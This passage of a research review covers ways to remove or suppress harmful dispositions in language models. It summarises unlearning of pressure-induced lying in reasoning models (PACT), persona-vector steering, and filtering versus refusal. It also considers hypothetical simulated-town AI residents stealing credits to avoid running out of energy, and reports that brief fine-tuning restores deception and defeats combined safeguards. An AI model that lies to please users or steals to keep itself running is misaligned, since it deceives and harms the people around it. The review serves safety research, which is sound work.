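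Other tests give conflicting results on whether existing ways of locating knowledge help. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, concluded from controlled experiments that they don't. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), changing randomly chosen regions of the network removed knowledge equally well. But *CLUE* (2025) found that methods that locate knowledge first preserved other abilities much better than gradient ascent and NPO did. These findings may be compatible, because a method that changes fewer weights could do less damage wherever those weights are. Only a comparison with randomly chosen weights can show whether the location itself matters.

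Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. They identified sets of weights that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed them. Directly deleting those weights removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

For crime and planning, the developer would also need to know what else each weight does. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, calculate the importance of each weight to the forget set, $s^f$, and to the retain set, $s^r$, by multiplying the weight by its gradient and ignoring the sign. One version of their method then ranks weights by

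$$\max(s^f-s^r,\;0)$$

Suppose one weight has an importance of 5 for burglary and 4 for errands, and another has 3 for burglary and 0 for errands. A method based only on importance for burglary would change the first weight. This method subtracts the importance for errands, which gives scores of 1 and 3, so it changes the second. Across eleven settings, it did less damage to performance on retained images that resembled the forgotten ones. However, the model was a small image classifier, and classifying pictures of cats and ships is very different from planning.

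*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about where knowledge is stored as only one input in choosing which weights to update, and also studies whether that choice should change later.

### Changing when a model deceives

A developer could leave the model's skill and knowledge in place and change only how the model tends to use them. Tang and Khanna (2026) did this for deception in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*. Deception resembles theft in that a model may know how to behave honestly and still not do so.

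Two reasoning models of 32 billion parameters, R1-Distill-Qwen and QwQ, answered each question twice, once under neutral conditions and once under pressure to say something false. The pressure was usually an instruction to keep the user happy, combined with a user who believed a wrong answer. A question went into the forget set only if the model answered correctly under neutral conditions and falsely under pressure. The forget set therefore contains contrasts in the model's own behaviour, and unlearning is meant to remove the link between the pressure and the lie.

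The simplest way to use such a pair is to train the model to give its neutral answer, with the neutral reasoning, even under pressure. This almost eliminated the lies. But because the neutral reasoning never mentioned the pressure, the models also learned to ignore the instructions that created it, including harmless ones. For example, they often gave away a friend's surprise when asked to keep it secret.

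Tang and Khanna's own method, PACT, adds a few words to the start of the reasoning, acknowledging the pressure and declining to let it affect the answer. It also uses a retain set of harmless instructions, such as playing a character or keeping a secret. Each cell below gives the result for R1-Distill-Qwen, then QwQ. The last column gives the percentage-point change on 300 school mathematics problems.

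| Training | Deceptive answers | Secrets kept, of 30 | Harmless instructions followed | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4%, 66.6% | 28, 27 | 82.4%, 94.2% | – |
| NPO | 25.0%, 2.5% | 25, 18 | 82.6%, 96.6% | +0.7, −0.3 |
| Neutral answers | 2.5%, 0.7% | 2, 2 | 54.8%, 74.8% | −0.6, +4.0 |
| PACT | 2.5%, 1.0% | 25, 28 | 81.4%, 93.6% | 0.0, −3.7 |

After PACT, the models were as accurate under pressure as under neutral conditions, so the knowledge was intact. Their mathematics and general knowledge scores stayed within four points of the original models' scores. R2MU, which Tang and Khanna adapted for comparison, left both models incoherent.

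The failure of the neutral answers matters a great deal for a resident of the simulated town. A resident gets the town's rules about energy, credits and votes from its instructions, so one that had learned to skim them might miss the rule that it must recharge. A test of ordinary reasoning wouldn't catch this, because the resident's mathematics score would have looked fine.

The same approach could work for theft. Researchers could place a model in the same shortage with and without an easy chance to steal, and keep the cases in which it stole only when it had the chance. They would then train it on the lawful plan it made without that chance, adding a sentence in which it notices the opportunity and declines it. Unlike gradient ascent on crime stories, this would give the model practice at lawful planning. GiRPO has a similar advantage because it rewards other ways of reaching the goal.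 But training on the model's own plans can't help where it can't yet find a lawful one. The targets would also span days instead of a single answer, and nobody has tried that.

How far such training would generalise is also uncertain. Tang and Khanna tested the models trained with neutral answers and found that they also lied less when the pressure was worded in new ways. But when the models had to play a person with something to hide, such as a company's spokesman, lying about facts fell only by about half, from 44% to 21% in one model and from 35% to 18% in the other. Few of the training examples were of this kind. Crime varies much more than flattery, and a resident that had learned not to steal credits might still present false evidence as real in a pitch.

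The removal is also shallow. Ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers brought PACT's deception rate, as measured by a text-matching program, back to 59.3% in QwQ and 78.6% in R1-Distill-Qwen. The skill of deceiving was still there, which makes the method both gentle and easy to reverse. Tang and Khanna made the neutral-answer version more resistant to such attacks by simulating them during training, but the models were then even less responsive to their instructions.

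### Turning a trait down

Steering a model's activations is a more direct way to weaken a disposition. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the calculation. The software collects activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

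$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{no trait}},\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here *h* is the model's activations while it runs, and α is a number that the developer chooses. A negative α suppresses the trait without retraining or any other change to the weights. The developer can also monitor activity along *v* for early signs of the trait. Anthropic also used these vectors during training to stop a model from acquiring a bad trait.

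A vector for theft would have to separate the wish to steal from everything else that differs between the two sets of responses. If the responses involving theft were also more carefully planned, *v* would contain some of the planning, and a negative α would suppress both. Matching the responses for length, number of steps and quality of the plan would reduce this problem. The damage can be severe. In experiments by Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, a model that learned to remove a direction associated with worked examples could then hardly solve mathematics problems. A developer should therefore test planning at several values of α before relying on the vector.

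Targeting a general trait such as "evil" might also fail to prevent theft, because a resident that steals to avoid running out of energy may not show much of whatever the "evil" vector represents. Anthropic has since linked assistant-like behaviour to a single direction, close to the directions for helpful, professional people. Keeping a resident near that direction might discourage theft without a separate vector for it, but it could also make the resident wait for orders while its energy ran down.

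### Choosing between removal and refusal

Refusal training is much easier for the developer, who doesn't have to map the weights or define crime in a way that holds for every document. In *ConceptGuard*, it separated harmful from harmless uses better than any of the unlearning methods. It also leaves the planning skill in the model, so there is still a risk that somebody will get past the refusals and use that skill for harm.

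How much that matters depends largely on who controls the weights. Once a developer has published them, anyone can fine-tune the model in private, and the developer can't recall the copies. In that case, filtering and masking are worth their drawbacks for knowledge such as how to make a virus spread more easily, which few people need and which could kill many. A developer that keeps the weights private can check what goes in and out of the model and block users who misuse it. For that setting, O'Brien and colleagues suggest training the model without the hazardous knowledge and letting trusted users connect it to a database that has it. This preserves lawful uses by relying on what is otherwise a weakness of filtering, that the model can still use whatever is in its prompt.

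Adding more safeguards can also block lawful uses. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking stopped filtered models from using hazardous biology even when a passage in the prompt contained the answer. This would keep the model from helping a terrorist who has the relevant papers, but also from helping a vaccine researcher who has them. Combining filtering with circuit breaking still failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

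Theft is a poor candidate for complete removal. The facts about it are mostly common knowledge, so removing them would barely hinder criminals. Many people need a model that understands theft, including shopkeepers, fraud investigators and anyone checking whether an email is a scam. A town resident also needs that understanding to guard its own credits.

The resident also faces a different threat than a published model does. Nobody is fine-tuning it to steal, so the main danger is that it will choose to or that a neighbour will persuade it to. Suppression may be enough to prevent this. When Tang and Khanna trained the neutral-answer models for 100 more steps on their own honest answers, the deception didn't return, although ten steps on deceptive answers restored it. Suppression can apparently last through ordinary use even if a deliberate attack can undo it.

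A resident that only refuses to steal is no closer to recharging, just like one whose reasoning REDaCT cuts short. The training also has to teach it to find a lawful source of credits. PACT's targets similarly reject the pressure and then answer the question.

Some crimes call for both approaches. A developer worried about burglary could remove detailed instructions for defeating particular alarms, which have few uses outside the security trade, and train the model not to act on the rest of what it knows. The developer would then have to test whether fine-tuning brings the instructions back and, separately, whether the model still refuses to steal when it is short of credits and still gets home in time to recharge.
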